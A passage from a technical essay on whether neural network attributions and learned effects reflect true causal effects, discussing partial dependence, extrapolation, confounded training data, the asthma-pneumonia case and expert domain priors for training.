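The expansion assumes a smooth network, but a network of ReLU units is not smooth. Its output is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the correction vanishes. The estimate is then $f(\mu)$, the prediction for a single average case. Suppose $\hat{y} = \max(0, a + b)$, where $b$ is −2 in half the cases and 2 in the other half. With $a$ set to 1, the predictions are 0 and 3, which average 1.5, but the formula gives 1 because it uses the mean of $b$, which is 0.

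Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. The softmax adds some curvature, so the correction is no longer zero, but the kinks in the hidden layers still contribute nothing to it.

The direct average has none of these problems, and it is now fast enough for tables of ordinary size. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) computes partial dependence curves from 25 values of each input and 300 rows of data, which takes only 7,500 predictions per input.

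### The experiments of Chattopadhyay and colleagues

Chattopadhyay and colleagues first trained a small network on the Iris dataset, which records petal and sepal length and width for flowers of three species. The network used ReLU units, so its estimates have the weakness just described. According to the causal regressors, small petals raised the predicted probability of *Iris setosa*, medium petals raised that of *versicolor*, and large petals raised that of *virginica*. A decision tree trained on the same data split the species at similar petal widths.

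The agreement is reassuring, but most methods would find this pattern on a dataset as easy as Iris. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also write that no other attribution method can give such a global view of a network, but they overlook partial dependence plots.

The next test used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. A sequence's class depended on whether its first three numbers were all close to 1 or all close to −1, and the rest were noise around zero. A recurrent network with a single hidden unit learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. In the paper's example, the average causal effects of the first three inputs were 0.48, 0.72 and 0, while Integrated Gradients gave 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2.

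To find out which was right about the third input, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced one input at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first input changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. They conclude that the network never used the third input.

The test supports a very small effect for that input, but the conclusion is too strong. Integrated Gradients gives exactly zero to any input that a network ignores, because the gradient is then zero along the whole line. A value of 0.2 means the third input affects the output somewhere between the baseline and the actual sequence. In most cases, the first two numbers probably determine the class by themselves, so the third cannot change it. The plots also show only positive contributions, so a zero may represent a negative value. The average causal effect ranks the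 second input above the first, although replacing the first changed about 200 times as many predictions. Integrated Gradients correctly ranks the first higher.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran a more realistic test on NASA flight data. On one flight, the pilot could not brake in time on a slippery runway, and the aircraft accelerated sharply after touchdown. They measured what affected the network's prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. Sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll during the preceding seven seconds had strong effects, which matched the flight data recorder's report. A normal flight showed no such pattern, and Integrated Gradients did not clearly distinguish the two flights. These results are encouraging, but they come from comparing only two flights by eye.

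They also studied a network that generates images of digits from ten variables for the digit's identity and ten for its style. Turning on the variable for a digit brightened the pixels where that digit appears. For the digit 8, one style variable controlled rotation, another size, and the others had no visible effect. This is the fairest test of the definition, because the style variables are independent by design and the researchers could sample them directly instead of using the Taylor approximation.

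### Combinations of inputs that never occur

Most real inputs are not independent, and changing one of them alone can produce cases unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If we set pregnancy to "yes" for everyone, the average includes predictions for pregnant men. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Positivity fails in such cases, so the network's predictions extrapolate from the training data.

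The four-variable example shows how much this can matter. When $W$ is 2, $Z$ is normally close to 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The average effect instead combines $W = 2$ with the values of $Z$ in the whole population, which average 4. Now compare two networks:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_1 &= 2x + z + w \\
f_2 &= 2x + z + w + 10\max(0,\; z + 2w - 8)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the data, $z + 2w$ has mean 4 and standard deviation 1, so the extra ReLU unit is active in only about one case in 30,000. A training set of a few thousand rows would rarely include one where the two networks' predictions differ. But when $W$ is set to 2 and the other inputs are left alone, $f_1$ predicts 14 on average and $f_2$ predicts about 22.9.

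Both numbers correctly describe their networks, but the average effect is an unreliable guide to how a network treats ordinary cases and unreliable evidence about the world. Part of the problem here comes from holding $Z$ fixed, since $Z$ would fall if someone actually raised $W$. Letting $Z$ fall would restore realistic pairs of $W$ and $Z$. But if someone sets $Z$ itself, $W$ does not respond, so the intervention would actually produce the unusual combinations.

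Hooker and Mentch tested how trained models behave away from their training data. They simulated an outcome that depended on ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. They measured each input's importance by how much the error grew when they shuffled its values among the rows. For random forests and neural networks, this measure ranked the two correlated inputs above three others with the same true coefficient. The ranking was correct for linear models, because a straight line fitted to the data continues in the right direction outside it. In a simpler simulation with two inputs, they trained 100 small neural networks, whose predictions differed from each other much more away from the data than near it.

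Selbæk and Hammer measured how much correlation between inputs damages partial dependence curves. They tried to rebuild each model's predictions by adding up its curves, and proved that this gives the best additive summary when the inputs are independent. With correlations of 0.85 between the inputs, the curves reproduced 90.5% of the variance in a random forest's predictions but only 54.1% for a neural network. Multiplying each curve by a fitted constant raised the network's figure to about 81%. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that extrapolation explains the difference between the models, since a forest's predictions stay within the range of values it learned while a network's can go far beyond it, but they did not test this.

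### Staying close to the data

One remedy is to draw new values for an input only from those that are plausible given the other inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues do this by converting each input to a normally distributed score, predicting the score from the other inputs, and shuffling only the prediction errors. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the original ones if the converted inputs are jointly normal. The method therefore needs a good model of how the inputs depend on one another.

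It also changes what we measure. For a linear function, Hooker and Mentch show that this kind of importance is proportional to how much an input still varies when the others are fixed. In the four-variable example, $W$ has a variance of 1 overall but only 0.2 once $Z$ is known, so its importance falls to a fifth even though its coefficient is unchanged. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this underestimate as serious a problem as the extrapolation that the method avoids. Computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs, involves the same choice between unrealistic cases and plausible ones.

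Hooker and Mentch also suggest retraining the model without the input and measuring how much accuracy falls. This avoids extrapolation, but the retrained model is a different one, so the drop in accuracy does not measure the input's effect in the original network.

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) proposes accumulated local effects as a replacement for partial dependence. The method keeps the original network and divides an input's range into narrow intervals. For each interval, it takes only the real cases that fall there, moves the input from one end of the interval to the other, and averages the change in the prediction. Adding up these averages across the intervals gives a curve. For $f_2$ above, the curve for $W$ has a slope of almost exactly 1, because the extra unit is inactive in nearly every real case.

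The advantage may be smaller in practice. On 13 real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that these curves reproduced 71.3% of the variance in models' predictions, compared with 70.2% for partial dependence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They think the method benefits from avoiding extrapolation but does worse when inputs interact, because each interval then contains a different mix of cases. Their test measures how well the curves reproduce predictions for ordinary cases, so it does not show which method better describes interventions.

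Accumulated local effects can also cancel out, as they do for $a(b - 5)$ if $a$ and $b$ are independent. Zhu and Apley's newer measure adds up the local changes along many separate paths through the data and calculates the variance of the resulting curves. It gives a higher score than the averaged curve whenever an input interacts with others, so it would show that $a$ has an effect. But the result is a single measure of importance and does not show whether increasing $a$ raises or lowers the prediction.

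The same difficulty arises with images, where researchers often test an explanation by removing the pixels it marks as important. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) cites evidence that removing pixels can create unnatural images and distort the ranking of explanation methods. In *Neural Networks Decoded*, Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) replace inputs with a fixed baseline value and argue that this isolates the inputs' causal effect. This isolates the effect on the network, but the altered input may be just as unnatural. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) instead uses a generative network to produce similar inputs and compares explanations on them.

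Comparing methods is difficult even without this problem. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Measures of explanation quality are not always reliable either. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, two common measures, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged versions better scores than the originals.

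## Why confounded training data distort the learned effects

Even an exact measurement of a learned effect may be wrong about the world, because ordinary training aims only at accurate prediction. Suppose a network outputs the number $c$ for inputs $x$. Its expected squared error on such cases is

$$E[(Y - c)^2 \mid x] = \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid x) + \big(E[Y \mid x] - c\big)^2$$

The first term does not depend on the network, so the error is smallest when $c$ equals $E[Y \mid x]$, the average outcome among cases with those inputs. Minimizing the usual loss for classifiers likewise gives the probability of each class for those inputs. A large network trained on plenty of data therefore comes close to $E[Y \mid x]$.

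Its gradient is usually close to the gradient of that average too, but this is less certain. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to the function $2x$ changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it makes the slope vary between 1 and 3.

### When the gradient equals the true direct effect

Write the real outcome as $Y = g(x, V)$, where $V$ stands for all the causes of $Y$ that the network does not receive and that the inputs do not affect, including noise. (If the network lacks a mediator, we can substitute the mediator's equation into $g$, as Corollary 1.1 does with hidden neurons. The effect through it then counts as part of the direct effect.) Averaging over $V$ and differentiating gives

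$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i} E[Y \mid x] = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\, p(v \mid x)\, dv + \int g(x, v)\, \frac{\partial p(v \mid x)}{\partial x_i}\, dv$$

The first integral is the true direct effect of $x_i$, averaged over cases with inputs $x$. The second is the change in the prediction due to the information $x_i$ gives about the unseen causes. Both improve predictions, so the network learns both.

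The gradient equals the true direct effect if the second integral is zero, which holds when the unseen causes are independent of $x_i$ given the other inputs. In practice, the inputs must include enough confounders to block every back-door path from $x_i$ to the outcome, and no input may be a consequence of the outcome. The data must also cover the relevant combinations of inputs (positivity).

The problem in Kancheti and colleagues' body-mass example is that the training data contain too few people who eat a lot and run little. The confounder, miles run, is already one of the network's inputs.

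### Distorted slopes in the four-variable example

In the four-variable example, we can calculate what a perfectly trained network would learn from any set of inputs. The table includes an extra variable, $S = Y + \text{noise}$, whose noise has the same variance as the noise in $Y$.

| Inputs | Slope on $X$ | Slope on $Z$ | Slope on $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X, Z, W$ (equal to the true direct effects) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
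| $X, Z$ | 2 | 0.6 | |
| $X, W$ | 2.4 | | −0.6 |
| $X$ | 2.67 | | |
| $X, Z, W, S$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With $X$ alone, the slope is the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ divided by the variance of $X$. The variance of $X$ is 0.25 × 5 + 1 = 2.25, because $Z$ has variance 5. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 2 × 2.25 + 2.5 − 1 = 6, where 2.5 is the covariance of $X$ with $Z$ and −1 is its covariance with $W$. The slope is therefore 6/2.25, or about 2.67. The network still explains about 94% of the variance in $Y$, so its accuracy does not reveal that the slope is a third too high.

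When the network also receives $W$, the slope on $X$ falls to 2.4, but the slope on $W$ has the wrong sign. The network now uses $X$ and $W$ to estimate the missing $Z$. Among cases with the same $W$, $X$ has variance 1.25 and its covariance with $Z$ is 0.5, so each extra unit of $X$ comes with 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 more of $Z$ on average. The slope on $X$ is therefore 2 + 0.4 = 2.4.

When $W$ is one unit higher, $Z$ is normally 2 lower and $X$ is 1 lower. If $X is unchanged instead, it is 1 higher than expected, which suggests $Z$ is also 0.4 higher than expected. The best guess is then that $Z$ is 1.6 lower, so the slope on $W$ is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6.

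This number is not a causal effect of any kind. The direct effect of $W$ is +1 and its total effect is −3. With $X$ held fixed by intervention, raising $W$ by one would lower $Z$ by 2 and $Y$ by 1.

With $X$ and $Z$ as inputs, the slope on $X$ is correct even though $W$ is missing, because $W$ affects $X$ only through $Z$. The slope on $Z$, however, is wrong. A network can therefore learn the correct effect for one input while learning an incorrect effect for another.

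The last row shows the damage from an input that is a consequence of the outcome. $S$ has no effect on $Y$, but it is a good clue to it. The other inputs predict $Y$ with an error of the same variance as the noise in $S$, so the best prediction is halfway between the two:

$$\hat{y} = 0.5\,(2x + z + w) + 0.5\,s$$

This halves every correct slope and gives $S$ a slope of 0.5 when its true effect is zero. If someone raised $X$ by one in the world, $S$ would rise by 2 and the prediction by 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, which is correct. But if $S$ is held fixed, as it is when taking the gradient, the prediction rises by only 1. In medicine, $S$ could be a record of drugs that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis.

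### Partial dependence and the back-door formula

A similar condition applies to partial dependence plots. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observe that the formula for these plots is the same as Pearl's back-door formula. Let $f$ be the fitted model, $X_i$ the input on the horizontal axis and $C$ all the other inputs:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{partial dependence:} \quad & E_C\big[f(x_i, C)\big] \\
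\text{back-door adjustment:} \quad & E[Y \mid do(X_i = x_i)] = E_C\big[E[Y \mid X_i = x_i, C]\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

If the model has learned the expected outcome and $C$ satisfies the back-door criterion, the two agree and the plot shows the true total effect of $X_i$. Zhao and Hastie call the back-door criterion a fairly strong requirement because it does not allow any of the other inputs to be a consequence of $X_i$.

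In the network with all three inputs, only $X$ meets the condition. The plot for $X$ has a slope of 2, which is its total effect. The plot for $Z$ has a slope of 1, although its total effect is also 2, because the averaging holds $X$ at its observed values instead of letting it change with $Z$.

Partial dependence plots still describe the network correctly even when the training data are confounded. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that a partial dependence plot shows the natural direct effect of an input on the model's output. It also defines a total dependence plot, in which the other inputs change with that input according to a causal model of how the inputs depend on one another.

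Zhao and Hastie apply a causal interpretation to house prices in 506 areas around Boston. In the raw data, houses farther from the city's employment centres cost more. In a random forest, greater distance lowers the predicted price when the other variables are held fixed, and most of the drop occurs very close to the centres. They interpret the increase in the raw data as the total effect of distance, which probably includes the effect of lower crime in the suburbs, and the decrease in the random forest as the direct effect.

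Zhao and Hastie also plot the effect of air pollution on the predicted price, which hardly changes until pollution reaches a high level and then drops. To read this as a total effect, they assume that pollution does not cause any of the other inputs, an assumption they call "quite reasonable". But one of those inputs is the proportion of poorer residents, and dirty air may well drive richer people away. If it does, the plot leaves out part of the harm that pollution does to prices. Zhao and Hastie do say that their causal assumptions are subjective, and that such plots should suggest hypotheses rather than replace a randomised experiment or a careful observational study.

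### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the mistake of reading every coefficient in a model as the same kind of effect. The second table in a medical paper often lists adjusted estimates for the main exposure and all the other variables, usually from a single model. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) illustrates the mistake using a model of how HIV infection affects ten-year stroke risk, adjusted for smoking and age.

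They assume that age affects smoking, that both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. If the model is correct, the coefficient for HIV is a total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out any effect through smoking or HIV. Many readers would interpret all three coefficients as total effects.

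The four-variable example has almost the same structure, with $W$ in place of age, $Z$ in place of smoking and $X$ in place of HIV. The slopes of 2, 1 and 1 are all correct direct effects, but only the slope on $X$ is also a total effect.

Westreich and Greenland then add an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because adjusting for smoking and age blocks every back-door path. The coefficient for smoking is now confounded. The coefficient for age is wrong too, because smoking is a collider between age and the unmeasured cause, so adjusting for smoking makes the two correlate.

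The bias can be large. In the four-variable example, suppose the noise in $Z$ also adds directly to $Y$. Measured from its mean of 4, this noise equals $Z + 2W - 4$, so a network that receives $Z$ and $W$ can work it out exactly, and the best prediction becomes

$$2x + z + w + (z + 2w - 4) = 2x + 2z + 3w - 4$$

The slope on $X$ is still 2. But the slope on $Z$ is 2 and the slope on $W$ is 3, although both still have a direct effect of 1.

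A single model cannot suit every variable because it applies the same adjustment to all of them, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* points out. *Reflection on modern methods*, which compares regression for prognosis with regression for intervention, concludes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. Attribution methods for neural networks can lead to the same fallacy, since they usually score every input of one network and rank the scores.

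### Missing confounders and correlated inputs

More data cannot correct a slope distorted by a missing confounder. A network that receives only $X$ will learn a slope near 2.67 from a few hundred rows and almost exactly 2.67 from a million. Testing it on new cases from the same source would not reveal the error, because 2.67 is the best slope for predicting them from $X$ alone.

Strongly correlated inputs can distort the slopes even when the network receives every confounder. Suppose $Z$ had no noise of its own, so that $Z = 4 - 2W$ in every case. Then $z + 2w - 4$ would always be zero, and a network could add any multiple of it without changing a single prediction on real data:

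$$\hat{y} = 2x + z + w + c\,(z + 2w - 4)$$

With $c = 0$, the slopes on $Z$ and $W$ are both 1. With $c = 1$ they are 2 and 3, and with $c = -1$ they are 0 and −1. All these networks fit equally well, so the random starting weights and the details of training determine which one we get.

Real inputs rarely determine one another exactly, so more data does help, but slowly. If the noise in $Z$ had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, estimating the slope on $W$ with the same precision would take about 80 times as many rows. It would be better to collect cases that break the correlation, for example by running an experiment that sets $Z$ independently of $W$.

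Zhao and Hastie's data on 398 car models may show this problem. Slower acceleration goes with better fuel economy, but weight, horsepower and engine size explain most of the correlation. Once the fitted models account for these variables, acceleration has little remaining effect, and its estimated direction differs among three learning algorithms. Correlated inputs would explain the difference, although the true effect may be too small to detect.

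When many networks fit equally well, an expert can use a correct domain prior to choose among them without making the predictions worse. When a confounder is missing, imposing the true slope makes the predictions less accurate, at least on data like the training data.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a misleading learned effect comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, published the original comparison of learning methods in 1997. Caruana, Lou and colleagues retell the story in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

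Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived.) But another method in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

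*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary on the conference site of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that when the researchers asked the doctors about the pattern, they thought it was probably real. Because asthma is so dangerous in pneumonia, the doctors said, hospitals probably admitted most of these patients immediately, and some perhaps straight to intensive care. The 2015 paper describes direct admission to intensive care as the usual practice. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. With such care, asthmatic patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

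A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatic patients home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma, 20% of asthmatic patients under ordinary care, and 5% of asthmatic patients under intensive care. If all the asthmatic patients in the training data got intensive care, a model learns that asthma halves the risk. If doctors then stop giving them intensive care because the model puts them at low risk, their death rate rises to 20%.

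The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to deal with the asthma pattern, such as removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

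Nobody seems to have shown that the networks had learned the pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks "certainly" had, because the rule learner had found it in the same data, but in his slides Caruana writes "probably". The inference is reasonable, and measuring the average causal effect of asthma on the networks' predictions would have tested it.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with 14,199 patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. They used an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each input plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Experts can inspect and edit such a model. It reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, effects the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that both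 groups of patients received earlier or more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone changes the model.

In the asthma case, intensive care is a mediator, because asthma leads to intensive care, which lowers the risk of death. People often describe the case as confounding, but intensive care does not cause asthma. The model may therefore have been right about the total effect of asthma under the hospitals' usual policy. It was wrong for decisions about admission, because those decisions would change the policy. Doctors needed to know a patient's risk if they sent the patient home, so the relevant effect of asthma is the controlled direct effect, with care fixed at the level a patient would get at home.

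The model's 46 inputs described each patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but not the care that followed. Adding care as an input might not have helped, because if every asthmatic patient got intensive care, there would be no data on how asthmatic patients fare without it.

### Models trained on treated patients

Recent medical research shows that the problem is still common. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) used records from King's College Hospital in London to predict which patients would die within 24 hours. Haemoglobin did no better than chance, while age was a much stronger predictor. Yet low haemoglobin can signal severe bleeding, which needs urgent treatment.

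Their explanation is that treatment for low haemoglobin works, so patients who would have died appear in the data as survivors. Nobody can treat old age, so its association with death remains. A model trained on such records may learn to find patients who will die whatever doctors do, rather than those they can save. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it, because haemoglobin might be a poor predictor of death within a day even without treatment.

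The distortion also affects tests of a model. If doctors treat the patients with high predicted risk, and the treatment works, fewer of them die than the model predicted. The model then appears to overestimate risk even if its predictions are accurate for untreated patients, as *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) explains. Testing only on untreated patients avoids this, but *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) warns that it can introduce selection bias, because doctors do not choose whom to treat at random. The control group of a randomised trial gives an unbiased test.

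Using a model can also make its errors look correct. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%, and a model predicts less than that for people who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, more of them die, and the new data appear to confirm the prediction.

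*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients in this way and still distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients well after a hospital starts using it. It also proves that if a model's predicted risks match the observed death rates both before and after deployment, the model is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes.

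Giving the model each patient's treatments as inputs may not correct the distortion, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are, and the records rarely capture everything the doctors saw. The treatment then acts as a sign of severe illness and can appear harmful. *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma*, which trained a neural network on inputs that included blood transfusions and drugs to raise blood pressure, acknowledges this risk. The opposite error is also possible. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients*, a systematic review, notes that successful preventive drugs can make high-risk patients look like low-risk ones, so a model may learn local prescribing habits instead of patients' underlying risk.

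Confounding is harder to correct when treatment is repeated, because each treatment changes the patient's condition, which then influences the next treatment. According to *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026), bias accumulates over the sequence of treatments, and adjusting for the patient's later condition removes part of the earlier treatment's effect from the estimate. Long sequences also leave few comparable patients who had different treatments. A model can still predict the recorded outcomes very well despite these problems.

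*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) shows the size of the error for an example patient, Jane, who has high blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model estimates her risk at 17.68% if she takes blood pressure drugs and 15.32% if she does not. Read as a causal effect, this difference would mean that the drugs raise her risk. It probably arises because doctors give these drugs to people who are already at higher risk. A second model, which takes the drugs' effect from earlier research instead of learning it from the records, estimates her risk at 12.79% with ten years of treatment and 17.25% without. Its overall predictive performance is only slightly lower.

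## Where the target effect comes from

Jane's second risk estimate relied on a drug effect from earlier research. Any method that corrects a learned effect needs a target like this, but experts can rarely give an exact number. Kancheti and colleagues therefore use domain priors, which can be any property of an input's true causal effect on the outcome.

### What experts can supply

The main kinds of prior are listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

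| Prior | Slope of the effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Positive (or negative) on average | Eating more raises body mass |
| Monotonic shape | Never changes sign | A higher test score never hurts a college application |
| U or J shape | Negative up to a turning point, then positive | Body mass and the risk of death |
| Diminishing returns | Positive but shrinking | Extra employees and a factory's output |
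| Zero effect | Zero everywhere | Skin colour in a face classifier |
| Full function | Known at every value | $2x$ for $X$ in the four-variable example |

A zero effect fixes the slope everywhere, so it constrains the effect as much as specifying a full function does. It is also often a rule rather than a belief about the world. If a bank must ignore race in loan decisions, the zero describes how the bank should decide. If loan officers discriminated in the past, race did affect the outcomes in the training data, and the zero-effect prior is false for those outcomes.

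Experts can also get their curves from confounded data. Kancheti and colleagues cite a paper about adjusting for reverse causality as one source for the J-shaped curve of body mass and mortality. Serious illness makes people lose weight, so thin people may die more often even if being thin does them no harm.

Monotonic priors are common in credit scoring. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) finds that well-chosen monotonic constraints can leave accuracy almost unchanged on large datasets, and advises institutions to check this on their own data. But a small loss of accuracy does not show that the learned effect is right. In the four-variable example, a network that receives only $X$ satisfies the prior "increasing" with no loss of accuracy, but its slope is a third too high.

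### Which effect a trial measures

An expert also has to know whether a prior describes a direct or a total effect. If the prior comes from a trial, this depends on the trial's design. Kancheti and colleagues imagine a trial of a weight-loss drug. Suppose that exercise alone lowers body mass index by 2 points, and that the drug lowers it by 1 point in people who do not exercise and by 2 points in people who do. Suppose also that 20% of people exercise without the drug and 60% exercise with it.

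| Exercise during the trial | Effect | Average drop due to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone exercises, thanks to free gym memberships | Controlled direct | 2 |
| Everyone keeps to the level they would have without the drug | Natural direct | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 |
| The organisers leave exercise alone | Total | 2.4 |

The average drop is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 points with the drug and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points without it, so the total effect is 2.8 − 0.4 = 2.4 points.

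The right target depends on the network's inputs. A target of 2.4 is correct if exercise is not an input. If exercise is an input, the network's gradient with respect to the drug is a direct effect, and a target of 2.4 would count the benefit of exercise twice.

Even the trial with free memberships may give the wrong target. Kancheti and colleagues define the network's average controlled direct effect by averaging over the mediator values in the data, not by fixing one value. If 20% of the people in the training data exercise, the matching target is 1.2, but the trial gives 2. The two numbers agree only when the drug works equally well with and without exercise.

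### From a shape to a formula

CREDO, the training method of Kancheti and colleagues, penalises the gap between the network's gradient and the gradient of the prior. It therefore needs a formula, even if the expert knows only a shape. They suggest these forms, where $t$ is the value of the input and $a$ and $b$ are positive:

| Prior | Formula | Behaviour for $t > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effect | $\alpha$ (any constant) | Flat |
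| U shape | $at^2$ | Rises throughout |
| J shape | $ae^{bt^2}$ | Rises throughout |
| Diminishing returns | $-at^3 + bt^2$ | Rises faster and faster, then more slowly, then falls |

The last formula has slope $2bt - 3at^2$. The slope grows until $t = b/3a$, shrinks to zero at $t = 2b/3a$, and is negative after that. With $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, the values at $t = 0, 1, 2, 3$ are 0, 2, 4 and 0. Returns diminish only between $t = 1$ and $t = 2$, and at $t = 3$ the factory produces no more than with no workers. Economics textbooks draw production curves like this because the first few workers can divide up the work. But an expert who says only "diminishing returns" probably means something closer to $\log(1 + 2t)$, whose slope is always positive and always shrinking. Kancheti and colleagues use that function in one of their synthetic tests.

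The other curves have similar problems. The U-shaped curve has its lowest point at $t = 0$, so it fits only if the input is rescaled to put the turning point there. The J-shaped curve is restricted to positive values, where it lacks the dip that distinguishes a J from an ordinary rising curve.

### Searching for the parameters

To choose $a$ and $b$, or the slope of a straight line, Kancheti and colleagues use a search:

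1. Pick a range for each parameter, from the expert if possible.
2. Draw values from the ranges and train a network with the resulting prior.
3. Measure its accuracy on validation data, which are labelled cases held back from training.
4. Repeat, and keep the values with the highest accuracy.

If the target effect is a straight line, they report that trying 10 to 20 slopes (such as 0.1 to 2 in steps of 0.1) is usually enough to match or beat ordinary training.

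Kancheti and colleagues tried different slopes for $X$ in the four-variable example, using a network that received $X$, $Z$ and $W$. The true slope of 2 gave the highest accuracy, 87.6%, compared with 87.0% for ordinary training. But accuracy alone cannot single out 2, because the network sorted cases into two classes instead of predicting $Y$. They say they got better results by applying the penalty to the scores the network computes before turning them into probabilities, and multiplying such a score by a positive number does not change the predicted class. So whatever positive slope the prior imposes on $X$, the network can give $Z$ and $W$ half that slope and classify every case exactly as before.

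The differences are also small, since each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.75 percentage points with about 2,000 test cases. If the classes are high and low values of $Y$, a network that had learned $2x + z + w$ would get at least 97% of cases right, so none of these networks was close to the best possible one.

The more serious weakness appears when a confounder is missing. Suppose the network predicts $Y$ itself and receives only $X$. If the prior imposes a slope of $b$ and the constant takes its best value, the expected squared error on validation data is

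$$1 + \sigma^2 + 2.25\left(b - \tfrac{8}{3}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the small variance of the noise in $Y$. The error is $1 + \sigma^2$ at the confounded slope of 2.67 and $2 + \sigma^2$ at the true slope of 2, or nearly twice as large. The validation data share the confounding of the training data, so they reward the wrong slope. A search from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.2 would choose 2.6. A search from 0.1 to 2 would return the right answer, but only because 2 is the end of the range.

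If the prior contradicts the correlation in the data, the search picks the weakest effect that the prior allows. Suppose a network learns from the runners' data to predict body mass from calories alone, and an expert insists on a positive slope. Every increase in the slope raises the validation error, so the search picks the smallest positive slope it tries.

Validation data from an experiment that set $X$ at random would fix this, because the slope that best fits such data is 2. But anyone with such data could estimate the slope directly. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert's prior is correct and leave checking it to future work. When they evaluate CREDO on real datasets, they also treat the function chosen by the search as the ground truth. A close match to that function shows that the penalty works, but not that the network has learned a true effect.

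### Estimating the target from data

Researchers can also estimate the target effect with methods designed to remove confounding. This makes most sense when they have more information during training than the network will have in use. In the four-variable example, they could record $Z$ for a research sample, adjust for it to get the correct slope of 2, and impose that slope on a network that receives only $X$.

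Much of this work is on text, where the input is the presence of a word. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) used estimates of words' effects to separate genuine signals from spurious ones, such as "Spielberg", which appears in many positive film reviews but does not itself express approval. They then used the results to choose which words a classifier could use.

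Removing a word completely can throw away useful information. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) give the example of a film review that contains "8/10". The rating can mislead a classifier if the rest of the review is clearly negative, but it helps if the rest is ambiguous. Bansal and Sharma therefore estimate how much the feature affects the label and train the classifier to match that effect.

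Let $t$ be 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, $r$ the rest of the text, $y$ the label and $g$ an ordinary classifier. The simplest estimate of the word's effect is the average of $g(r, 1) - g(r, 0)$, but this inherits any mistake in $g$. A doubly robust estimator adds a correction based on the classifier's errors:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[g(r_i, 1) - g(r_i, 0)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha(r_i, t_i)\,\big[y_i - g(r_i, t_i)\big]$$

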